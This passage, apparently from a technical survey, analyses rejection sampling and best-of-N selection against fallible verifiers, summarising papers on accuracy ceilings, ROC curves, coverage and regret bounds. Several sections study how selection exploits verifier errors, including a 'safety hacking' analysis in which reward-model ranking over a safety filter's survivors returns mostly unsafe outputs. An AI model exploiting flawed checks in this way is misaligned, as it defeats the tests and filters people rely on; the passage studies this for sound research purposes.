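| Base accuracy $\pi$ | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 88.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 66.7% | 7.4 |
| 0.03 | 35.8% | 13.2 |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 17.1 |

This is awkward, because people mostly turn to repeated sampling for problems that the model rarely solves.

### Unit tests with gaps

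Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both. The study used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. It collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. One typical false acceptance was a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

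Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several weak models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so sampling until a program passed could not raise those models to GPT-4o's accuracy, however many samples were allowed.

The work also covers how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one that passed incurred a fixed penalty, and finding nothing scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Across the settings, the best limit was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation.

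A finite optimum seems to contradict the argument that every draw is equally reliable. That argument holds for one prompt, though, and a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. The easy tasks drop out after an attempt or two, which leaves the hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues capture this in a model with two kinds of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 87% of attempts at the easy tasks (58% of all tasks) and 13% of attempts at the hard ones, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Applying Bayes' rule attempt by attempt gives:

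| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns an incorrect program | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, a third attempt lowers the score on average. If the penalty is twice the reward, even a second attempt lowers it, and at ten times the reward it is best to make no attempts. If there is no penalty, another attempt never lowers the score, because giving up earns nothing either. The best number of attempts also varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

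The term "false-positive rate" is ambiguous here. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar measured $F$, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, on the same HumanEval data and found that it is higher for strong models. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two quantities are different, so both findings can hold at once. If the tests accepted every correct program, a weak model with $\pi = 0.1$ and $F = 0.015$ would have 88% accuracy among passing programs, and a strong model with $\pi = 0.9$ and $F = 0.31$ would have 97%. The strong model's accuracy is higher because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are subtler and pass more often.

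$F$ depends on the generator as well as the tests, so developers need to measure it again when they change the generator. For verifiers that give a score, adjusting the threshold for the new generator may be enough. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of them. Setting the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, reduced that number to 9.

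### Scored verifiers and the ROC curve

A verifier that gives a score can use different thresholds, each with its own $T$ and $F$. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $T$ against $F$ as the threshold varies. In the top right corner, the verifier accepts everything, so $T = F = 1$ and the accuracy is $\pi$. A stricter threshold moves the verifier along the curve towards the origin.

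Dorner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, prove that for a single prompt the accuracy of both threshold rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on $\pi$ and this curve. For the threshold rule, the formula above already shows it. For best-of-N, consider an incorrect candidate whose score, used as a threshold, would give the false acceptance rate $F$. It wins if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, and each does so with probability

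$$\psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F)).$$

By the definition of $F$, incorrect outputs are spread evenly along the horizontal axis. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the incorrect winner, so

$$\text{accuracy of best-of-}N = 1 - N(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF.$$

This formula is the quantile identity from the previous section rewritten in terms of $F$, since $\psi(F)$ is the candidate's score quantile. With a perfect verifier, $T(F) = 1$ everywhere and the formula reduces to $1-(1-\pi)^N$, the probability that at least one candidate is correct.

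#### The shared ceiling

Under strong selection only the highest scores matter, and these correspond to the part of the curve next to the origin. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $\alpha$, a correct output is $\alpha$ times as likely as an incorrect one to reach the very top scores. Both rules then approach the same limit:

$$\text{limiting accuracy} = \frac{\alpha\pi}{\alpha\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

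For a slope of 9 and a base accuracy of 0.1, the limit is $0.9/(0.9+0.9) = 50\%$. Reaching 90% on the same prompt would take a slope of 81, and 99% would take 891. The limit is 100% if the verifier ranks some correct outputs above every incorrect one, or if the slope at the origin is infinite. The slope is infinite when the scores of correct and incorrect outputs follow bell curves of equal width and the correct ones have the higher average.

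A respectable verifier can have a ceiling this low. Let the curve run straight from the origin to the point $F = 0.1$, $T = 0.9$, and from there straight to the top right corner. The area under it, a common summary of a classifier's quality, is 0.90, meaning that the verifier ranks a correct output above an incorrect one nine times out of ten. For $\pi = 0.1$ the two rules perform as follows:

| Average number of draws | Best-of-N | Threshold rule |
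|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 31.9% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Dorner and colleagues show that exponential tilting with a pass/fail score becomes the threshold rule as $\beta$ approaches zero. Because the tilted distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they suggest that the same accuracy ceiling may apply to models trained against a fallible verifier.

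#### Why thresholding is cheaper

Dorner and colleagues prove that the threshold rule does at least as well as best-of-N with the same average compute if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. A higher score then never indicates a lower chance of being correct, so the quality curve $Q$ from the previous section never falls.

The weights from that section give a short proof. A threshold rule that takes $N$ draws on average accepts the top $1/N$ of outputs by score and makes each of them $N$ times more probable. Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by $Nu^{N-1}$, which is never more than $N$, so it must leave some weight on outputs below the top $1/N$. If quality never falls as the score rises, moving that weight into the top $1/N$ cannot lower average quality. The proof also holds when the true reward is not binary.

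The threshold rule stops as soon as it accepts an output, which leaves more draws for runs where a correct output takes longer to appear. With a perfect verifier and $\pi = 0.3$, it always returns a correct output and needs 3.3 draws on average, while best-of-10 is right 97% of the time.

Concavity also rules out over-optimisation, because it means $Q$ never falls, so neither a stricter threshold nor a larger $N$ lowers accuracy. With right-or-wrong outputs, more selection can therefore do harm only if the curve is non-concave somewhere, for example when a group of wrong outputs scores higher than most correct ones.

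#### Early gains do not predict late ones

The accuracy gained from the first few draws depends on the top right of the curve, while the ceiling depends on the bottom left. For example, going from one candidate to two raises best-of-N accuracy by $\pi(1-\pi)(2A-1)$, where $A$ is the area under the curve, which the slope at the origin hardly affects.

In the table above, the threshold rule reaches 45.1% accuracy at an average of five draws. Measurements up to that point are compatible with accuracy improving no further or rising to 100% with more draws, even if the verifier's curve is concave. If the curve need not be concave, accuracy could also fall to zero. Dorner and colleagues prove this in general for the threshold rule. They also show that best-of-N results up to any fixed $N$ are compatible, to any precision, with limits of 0% and 100%. Narrowing this range requires assumptions about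 how the scores of correct and incorrect outputs are distributed.

#### The experiments

To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers on two sets of mathematics problems, Cobbe and colleagues' grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH500. The verifier reasoned about each answer and then graded it from 0 to 10. In most experiments it did this five times, and the score was the average grade.

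For a handful of individual questions, 1000 answers were sampled and scored to estimate the ROC curve, and the predicted accuracies were compared with simulated runs. The predictions were very accurate, with absolute errors below one percentage point for one question with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator. However, the simulated runs drew on the same 1000 answers as the estimated curves, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can predict accuracy on new data. On another question, best-of-N accuracy under different verifiers was almost identical up to three candidates and then diverged. The threshold rule also beat best-of-N with a verifier whose ROC curve was not quite concave.

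The aggregate experiments used the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B grading them. If the threshold rule accepted none of 25 draws, the question counted as wrong. On both sets the rule beat best-of-N for the same average compute, and the gap closed as the number of draws grew. On GSM8K the two verifiers did equally well with few draws, and the larger one did better with more. These results go beyond the theorems, which apply to one question at a time. In practice, the rule often stopped after a few draws even at the highest possible threshold, because many answers got full marks and a threshold can't separate answers that share the top score.

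### When mistakes repeat

The formulas so far assume a single prompt with fixed rates. In practice, some problems go unsolved in every attempt, and some wrong answers are accepted by every judge. Iyengar's October 2026 study uses public data from seven benchmarks to measure how much these cases matter.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts produce at least one correct answer for 61% of the problems. This would be 96% if all problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Mixing in Gemma-7B gave a gain of 1.6 points, rather than the 5 points expected if the two models failed independently, because they fail on the same problems.

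Asking several judges about the same answer is an obvious way to reduce $F$, and it works if their mistakes are independent. Iyengar gives the exact condition for the case where they are not. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the acceptance rates when the majority of $k$ verdicts decides. The ceiling falls, compared with a single verdict, exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority of very many verdicts accepts 60%, because it accepts all of the first group and none of the second. If the judges all accept the same 90% of correct answers, voting doesn't change that rate, and for $\pi = 0.4$ the accuracy ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. But if each correct answer instead has a 60% chance of being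 accepted by a judge, the majority accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the extra false acceptances.

Iyengar tested this with the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were accepted by at least six of the eight. Going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised $F$ from 0.507 to 0.534 and $T$ from 0.931 to 0.955, and it lowered the ceiling on 61% of the questions. But the average ceiling barely changed, and measured success changed by at most 0.3 points, so on this benchmark the extra verdicts cost money without doing much good or harm. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, $F$ fell by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

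Average error rates predict that gain poorly because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Using a single $T$ and $F$ for all GPQA questions gave forecasts of 3.7 and 10.0 points. Forecasting the gain for each question and then averaging brought the forecasts within 0.2 points of the actual gains.

Iyengar proposes labeling a small pilot sample, estimating the rates and their correlations from it, and using the success formula to choose the models, the number of samples and the number of checks. On new tasks, the best variant of this method in each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Treating errors as independent made the losses 1.2 to 4.8 times as large. The method still assumes that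 different answers to the same question are independent draws, so it doesn't account for near-duplicates.

### Limiting how far selection may go

A developer may not want to select as hard as the verifier allows. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study samplers that must stay close to the base model, and combine the ROC curve with *coverage*, which describes how much probability the base model gives to the outputs that a better policy would produce. They require that

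$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] \le C.$$

The left side is the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the returned outputs. For a threshold rule that accepts a share $s$ of draws, this factor is $1/s$ for every returned output, which is also the expected number of draws.

Under this limit, even a perfect verifier may not be able to reach 100%. If a policy returns correct outputs with probability $m$ and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, the left side equals $1 + (m-\pi)^2/(\pi(1-\pi))$. Setting this equal to $C$ gives the best possible accuracy,

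$$m = \pi + \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)(C-1)},$$

which reaches 1 at $C = 1/\pi$. The difference $m - \pi$ is the *optimal transport cost*, the smallest share of the base model's outputs that one would have to replace to get the best policy.

With a fallible verifier, the sampler's accuracy falls short of $m$ by

$$(m - \pi)(1 - \alpha J), \qquad J = T - F.$$

Here $J$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of a yes/no test, and $\alpha$ is now a factor that depends on $C$, $\pi$ and $s$. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish three ranges of $C$:

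- For small $C$, the shortfall grows in proportion to $\sqrt{C-1}$. To respect the limit, the sampler must sometimes return outputs that the verifier rejects. In the example with $\pi = 0.3$, $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.05$, a limit of $C = 2$ allows a best accuracy of 75.8%. The sampler reaches 68.8% with 2.5 draws on average.
- For $C$ between $1/\pi$ and $1/s$, the result depends on whether the verifier accepts more or fewer outputs than are actually correct. A strict verifier with $T = 0.6$ and $F = 0.02$ accepts fewer. As $C$ grows from 3.3 to 5.2, the best accuracy stays at 100% while the sampler is still improving, so its shortfall drops from 23 points to 7. If the verifier accepts more outputs than are correct, the sampler stops improving first and the shortfall keeps growing.
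- For larger $C$, nothing changes any more. The shortfall is $F(1-\pi)/s$, which is the error rate from Bayes' rule, and in the original example it is 11.5 points.

The analysis is therefore most useful when $C$ is small, and when $C$ is large it gives the familiar accuracy ceiling. Youden's index $J$ alone doesn't determine that ceiling. A verifier with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$ and another with $T = 0.8$ and $F = 0$ both have $J = 0.8$, but for $\pi = 0.1$ their ceilings are 50% and 100%.

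In simulations with answers from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, averaged over 5000 runs, the shortfall followed the predicted shape. The samplers require a value for $s$, the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. Because $s$ is usually unknown in advance, Mukherjee and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. A wrong value changes the accuracy, but $s$ can be estimated by counting acceptances, without knowing which outputs are correct.

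### When a safety filter decides what the reward score can choose from

Many systems remove the outputs that a safety model classifies as unsafe, then pick the remaining output that a reward model scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto analyse this combination in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026). If the system picked at random among the outputs that pass the filter, Bayes' rule would give the share of unsafe ones, with "safe" in place of "correct", and that share would not depend on $N$. Picking by reward can change the share drastically.

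In the toy example, 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. A random choice among the accepted outputs is therefore unsafe 2.5% of the time. Safe outputs have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the error in the estimated reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With $N = 8192$ draws, there are about 3200 safe candidates, whose highest estimated reward is typically around 1.5, and about 80 unsafe ones, whose highest is around 2.6. In the simulation, the share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at $N = 1$ to 99.96% at $N = 8192$, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

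Wachi and colleagues derive bounds for any $N$. Choose a score level $t$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that a draw passes the filter, scores above $t$, and is safe or unsafe respectively. If at least one unsafe candidate clears the level and no safe one does, the system returns an unsafe output. The probability of an unsafe result is therefore at least

$$(1-a)^N - (1-a-b)^N.$$

If 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the bound is $1 - 0.99^N$, which equals the share of misjudged outputs in the previous section's example. As in that example, good average accuracy does not prevent the failure. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which a share $\varepsilon$ of draws is unsafe but passes, and the root-mean-square errors of both scores shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Drawing a few times $1/\varepsilon$ outputs still makes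 an unsafe result nearly certain.

The effect was much milder with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. They used a classifier from the HarmBench project, itself a learned model, as the ground truth for safety. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at $N = 1$ to 13.4% at $N = 256$. With the Skywork reward model and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

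They then split these figures by cause. At $N = 256$, every candidate that passed the filter was unsafe in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, safe candidates also passed, but an unsafe one received a higher reward. The difference between the two models' totals therefore came entirely from how they ranked the same responses.

The coverage measure limits the probability of an unsafe output for every $N$. Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter. If a selection rule makes the outputs it returns at most $C$ times as probable, on average, as a random choice among accepted outputs would, then the probability of an unsafe output differs from $\kappa$ by at most $\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$. This expression is the same as the optimal transport cost, with unsafe outputs in place of correct ones.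 For $\kappa = 0.025$ and $C = 2$, at most 18% of returned outputs can be unsafe, compared with nearly 100% for unrestricted selection in the toy example.

A coverage limit doesn't remove unsafe outputs that passed the filter, and it restricts how far the sampler can follow a reward model even when that model ranks safe responses higher. With Skywork as the reward model and $N = 256$, a sampler that Wachi and colleagues designed to respect a coverage limit returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N on the filtered responses.

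## How much true reward can a given average error cost?

The formulas for right-or-wrong outputs need separate error rates for correct and incorrect outputs. When quality takes many values, a developer may know only the verifier's average error on a sample of labeled outputs. Huang and colleagues worked out how much true reward a sampler can lose given only that average.

Their analysis treats one prompt at a time and writes $\varepsilon^2$ for the verifier's mean squared error under the base model, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta^2]$. The bounds have to hold for very different verifiers that share the same $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every score might be off by 0.01, or one score in 100 might be off by 0.1 with the rest exact, or one in 10,000 might be off by 1, again with the rest exact.

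### Regret and coverage

Let $p$ be the sampler's output distribution. We measure its loss of true reward relative to a *comparison policy* $q$, which can be any other distribution over outputs. We don't need to be able to run $q$, so it could be a policy that returns only flawless proofs. The *regret* is the difference in average true reward, $\mathbb{E}_q[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_p[r^*]$.

No selection rule can return an output that the base model never produces, so the regret also depends on how often the base model produces the outputs that $q$ would return. Huang and colleagues describe this with the *coverage coefficient*

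$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The coefficient $C$ is the quantity that Mukherjee and colleagues bounded for the sampler, applied here to the comparison policy $q$. It equals 1 if $q$ is the base model. If $q$ returns only the best 1% of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions, then $C = 100$. A larger coefficient means worse coverage.

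### From average error to selected error

To bound the average error of the returned outputs, write it with the weights $w = p/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,\delta] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta^2]} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w]\;\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $\mathbb{E}_p[w]$ is the average amount by which selection raises the probability of the outputs it returns. This step, called a change of measure, was used for learned scores before language models existed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) traces error amplification that depends on coverage to work on dynamic programming and reinforcement learning from 2003 onwards.

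Best-of-N makes no output more than $N$ times as probable, so this factor is at most $N$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[\delta] \le \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The left side is the gap between the average estimated reward and the average true reward of the returned outputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 candidates, the gap can be at most 0.1. (The weights by rank, $Nu^{N-1}$, give a slightly better result. Their average over returned outputs is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, which lowers the limit to 0.071.)

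A simple example comes close to this limit. Suppose a share $1/N$ of outputs have a true reward of $b - \varepsilon\sqrt N$ but an estimated reward just above $b$, while all other outputs have a true and estimated reward of $b$.

- The mean squared error is $\frac1N(\varepsilon\sqrt N)^2 = \varepsilon^2$, apart from the tiny excess over $b$.
- Best-of-N returns an overrated output whenever it draws one, which has probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, at least 0.63.

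The average true reward is therefore at least $0.63\,\varepsilon\sqrt N$ below $b$. A policy that returns only ordinary outputs would get $b$, and its coverage coefficient is barely above 1. For $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at least 0.063 and the upper bound is 0.071, so the bound can't be improved by much.

The construction uses a different verifier for each $N$, but a single verifier can stay fairly close to the bound over a wide range of $N$. If its error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-u}$ at score quantile $u$, and constant within the top one in 10,000 outputs, it overrates the returned outputs by roughly half of $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ at every $N$ up to 1000.

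### The full guarantee for best-of-N

Best-of-N can incur regret by choosing an overrated output, but also because, with few candidates, it may not draw anything as good as $q$ would return. Huang and colleagues account for both sources of regret by imagining a second sampler that imitates $q$ using the same $N$ candidates.

The imitator goes through the candidates and accepts each with probability $q(y)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, capped at 1. It returns outputs with a density ratio $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ above $M$ too rarely, but by Markov's inequality these make up at most a fraction $C/M$ of outputs drawn from $q$. It may also reject all $N$ candidates, with probability roughly $e^{-N/M}$. Setting $M$ to $N$ divided by a logarithmic factor makes this probability negligible and the bound on the fraction about $C/N$, up to that factor.

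Best-of-N picks the highest score among the same candidates, so its estimated reward is never lower than the imitator's. That leaves the difference between estimated and true reward. The verifier may underrate the imitator's outputs by something of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and overrate the outputs of best-of-N by up to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $N$ is at least a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the result is

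$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ term has disappeared because $N$ is larger than $C$.

The first term falls as $N$ grows and the second rises. Take $R_{\max} = 1$ and ignore constants and logarithms. The two terms are equal at

$$N = \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad\text{where each is}\qquad (C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}.$$

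For $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives $N \approx 137$ and a loss of about 0.117. At this rate, halving the loss takes an eightfold reduction in the verifier's mean squared error.

The constants are not small. The proof gives an explicit version of the bound, which for $R_{\max} = 1$ is

$$\frac{C\ln(4/\varepsilon^2)}{N} + 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \varepsilon + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

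For the same $C$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound is lowest at around 1050 candidates, where it is 0.58. A guarantee of losing no more than 58% of the reward range is of little practical use, so the theorem is more useful for describing how the worst-case loss scales with $C$, $\varepsilon$ and $N$.

### A floor for every sampler

Could a cleverer selection rule avoid the loss? Only in part. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any sampler and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, some problem with these values of $C$ and $\varepsilon$ leaves a regret of at least

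$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the numerical example, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.04, about a third of the 0.117 for best-of-N. With the factor of ¼ the floor is 0.01.

A small example shows why some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the base model produces $C$ different outputs with equal probability, and the verifier gives each a score of $1/2$. One output has a true reward of $1/2 + \varepsilon\sqrt C$, and the rest have a true reward of $1/2$. The mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, and a policy that always returns the better output has coverage coefficient $C$. The scores are identical, so a sampler can't use them to identify the better output. Any sampler must return at least one of the outputs with probability at most $1/C$. If that is the better output, the regret is at least $(1-1/C)\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, or 0.0375 for $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Drawing more candidates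 doesn't lower this bound, because they all get the same score.

The general proof works for any base model. It uses a score that is the same for every output and a true reward chosen to exploit the sampler's weaknesses. A sampler that greatly raises the probability of rare outputs can do worse than the base model, while one that stays close to the base model cannot match the comparison policy. In this proof, the true reward can fall outside the range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem and the upper bounds do not cover exactly the same problems. In the small case, the true reward stays within that range as long as $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ is at most ½.

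A sampler can guarantee lower regret if it may submit several answers and only the best one counts. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting with the same squared error and a single best answer. With $k$ submissions, the lowest regret that any sampler can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2/k}$, plus the verifier's error on the best answer. Four submissions therefore halve the first term compared with one. If best-of-N submits its $k$ top-scoring answers, its worst-case regret still grows with $N$. It is at least of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2/k}$, until it reaches the full reward range.

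### Why best-of-N can miss the floor

Best-of-N has only one setting, $N$, which determines both how many good outputs it finds and how strongly it selects on the verifier's errors. Huang and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the true reward that can be lost as a result.

The first is that for every $N$ there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which best-of-N has a regret of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, again until the regret reaches the full reward range. The proof uses a construction like the one above, in which the overrated outputs have a share of $1/(2N)$, so best-of-N returns one of them at least 39% of the time.

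The second concerns the choice of $N$. For every $N$, there is a problem on which the regret is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, even though $C$ stays small. This matches the cube-root rate, so a sharper analysis could not show that best-of-N reaches the floor.

The proof of the second bound needs a comparison policy that sometimes returns outputs extremely rare under the base model. If the outputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the base model returns output $i$ with probability $3/4^i$, and the comparison policy returns it with probability $1/2^i$. The density ratio is $2^i/3$, which doubles at each step until some index $I$ and stays constant after that. The coverage coefficient is only $(I+1)/3$. For $I = 20$ it is 7, although the largest density ratio is about 350,000.

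The comparison policy returns an output numbered above $m$ with probability $2^{-m}$, and the base model does so with probability $4^{-m}$. If $2^m = 2N$, the comparison policy returns such an output with probability $1/(2N)$, while $N$ draws from the base model include one with probability at most $1/(4N)$. If only these outputs are valuable, any method of choosing among the $N$ candidates has regret of order $1/N$. The possible loss is therefore about $1/N$ when $N$ is small and about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ when $N$ is large. These two losses are equal at $N = \varepsilon^{-2/3}$, where both are $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is 0.046 at about 22 candidates.

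The theorem allows a different problem for each $N$. It limits what a developer can guarantee by choosing $N$ from $C$ and $\varepsilon$ alone, but on any particular problem some value of $N$ may do much better.

#### Uniform coverage

Best-of-N does better if no density ratio is very large. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest value of $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for any output, which Huang and colleagues call the *uniform coverage coefficient*. It is never smaller than $C$. If the imitator sets $M = C_\infty$, it no longer returns any output too rarely, and it fails only when it rejects every candidate. The first term of the bound then shrinks like $e^{-N/C_\infty}$ instead of $C/N$. About $C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ candidates are enough, and the regret is at most of order

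$$\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}.$$

This scales with the square root of $\varepsilon^2$, as the floor does. If both coefficients are 16 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the new formula gives a loss of 0.086 at $N \approx 74$, while the cube-root formula, with its own logarithm included, gives 0.195. But in the example with numbered outputs, $C_\infty$ is so large that the new formula gives a loss greater than 1.

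*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed measure that explains both cases. Its *coverage profile* is the probability that an output drawn from $q$ has a density ratio of at least $N$. The paper proves that the regret of best-of-N with about $N$ draws is of the same order as this probability when the score is an exact success-or-failure reward. The profile is at most $C/N$, and is zero once $N$ exceeds $C_\infty$.

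When outputs are either right or wrong, the natural comparison policy returns only correct outputs, in the same proportions as the base model. Each correct output has a density ratio of one divided by the base accuracy, so the two coefficients are equal and a well-chosen $N$ gives the square-root rate up to a logarithmic factor. When the coefficients differ, the gap comes from best-of-N rather than the problem itself, because a more cautious sampler designed by Huang and colleagues reaches the floor up to a constant factor.

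### How loose is the bound in the four-output example?

The earlier example, in which misjudged outputs make up 1% of draws, has $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0225$, so $\varepsilon = 0.15$. A policy that always returns good outputs has a true reward of 1 and a coverage coefficient of $1/0.10 = 10$. The table compares the actual values with the bounds, again leaving out the constants and logarithms in the full bound.

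| $N$ | Actual overrating of returned outputs | Limit $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ | Actual regret | Full bound $C/N + \varepsilon\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.300 | 0.357 | 2.80 |
| 17 | 0.236 | 0.618 | 0.226 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 0.712 | 1.200 | 0.475 | 1.36 |
| 256 | 1.386 | 2.400 | 0.924 | 2.44 |

The limit on overrating is five times the actual value at $N = 4$ and less than twice the actual value at $N = 64$. It is closest to the actual value near $N = 125$, where the chance of drawing a misjudged output is large but still rising. Beyond that the limit keeps growing, although no output is overrated by more than 1.5. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a bound that uses the largest error instead of the average and stays finite as $N$ grows. Here the largest error is the better limit from $N = 100$ onwards.

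The full bound is much looser. Regret in this example cannot exceed 1, but the bound is above 1 at every $N$ in the table. The version with explicit constants is above 1 for every $N$, so it doesn't rule out any possible regret.

If the misjudged outputs are a hundred times rarer, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.015 and the value of the cube-root formula falls to 0.131. The actual regret at the best $N$ is only 0.007, nearly twenty times smaller, because a defect this rare has little effect at such a small $N$, by the invisible-tail lemma.

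The change-of-measure step also applies to the other selection rules. Thresholding at 1 and tilting with $\beta = 0.25$ inflate probabilities by similar average factors, 9.1 and 9.7, so the bounds on overrating are also similar, at 0.45 and 0.47. The actual overrating is 0.14 for thresholding and 0.43 for tilting, because tilting favors the misjudged outputs and thresholding doesn't. The bound misses this difference because it depends only on the average inflation.

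### What the bounds assume

The analysis bounds the true and estimated rewards by $R_{\max}$. Without a limit on the true reward, failing to draw a single very rare output could reduce the true reward by any amount.

The formula also requires $\varepsilon$ to be measured on the base model's own outputs for the given prompt, so an error measured on human-written answers or a different model's outputs can't be used. Averaging over prompts is less of a problem because the square root is concave. The average overrating across prompts is at most $\sqrt N$ times the root of the average $\varepsilon^2$, provided the prompts come from the same distribution, though individual prompts can be far worse than the average.

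$\varepsilon^2$ is hard to estimate when large errors are rare. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is overrated by a full point and every other score is exact. A developer who labels 1000 random outputs has about a 90% chance of finding no errors and estimating $\varepsilon$ as zero. Its true value is 0.01, which is enough to allow a noticeable loss of true reward at large $N$.

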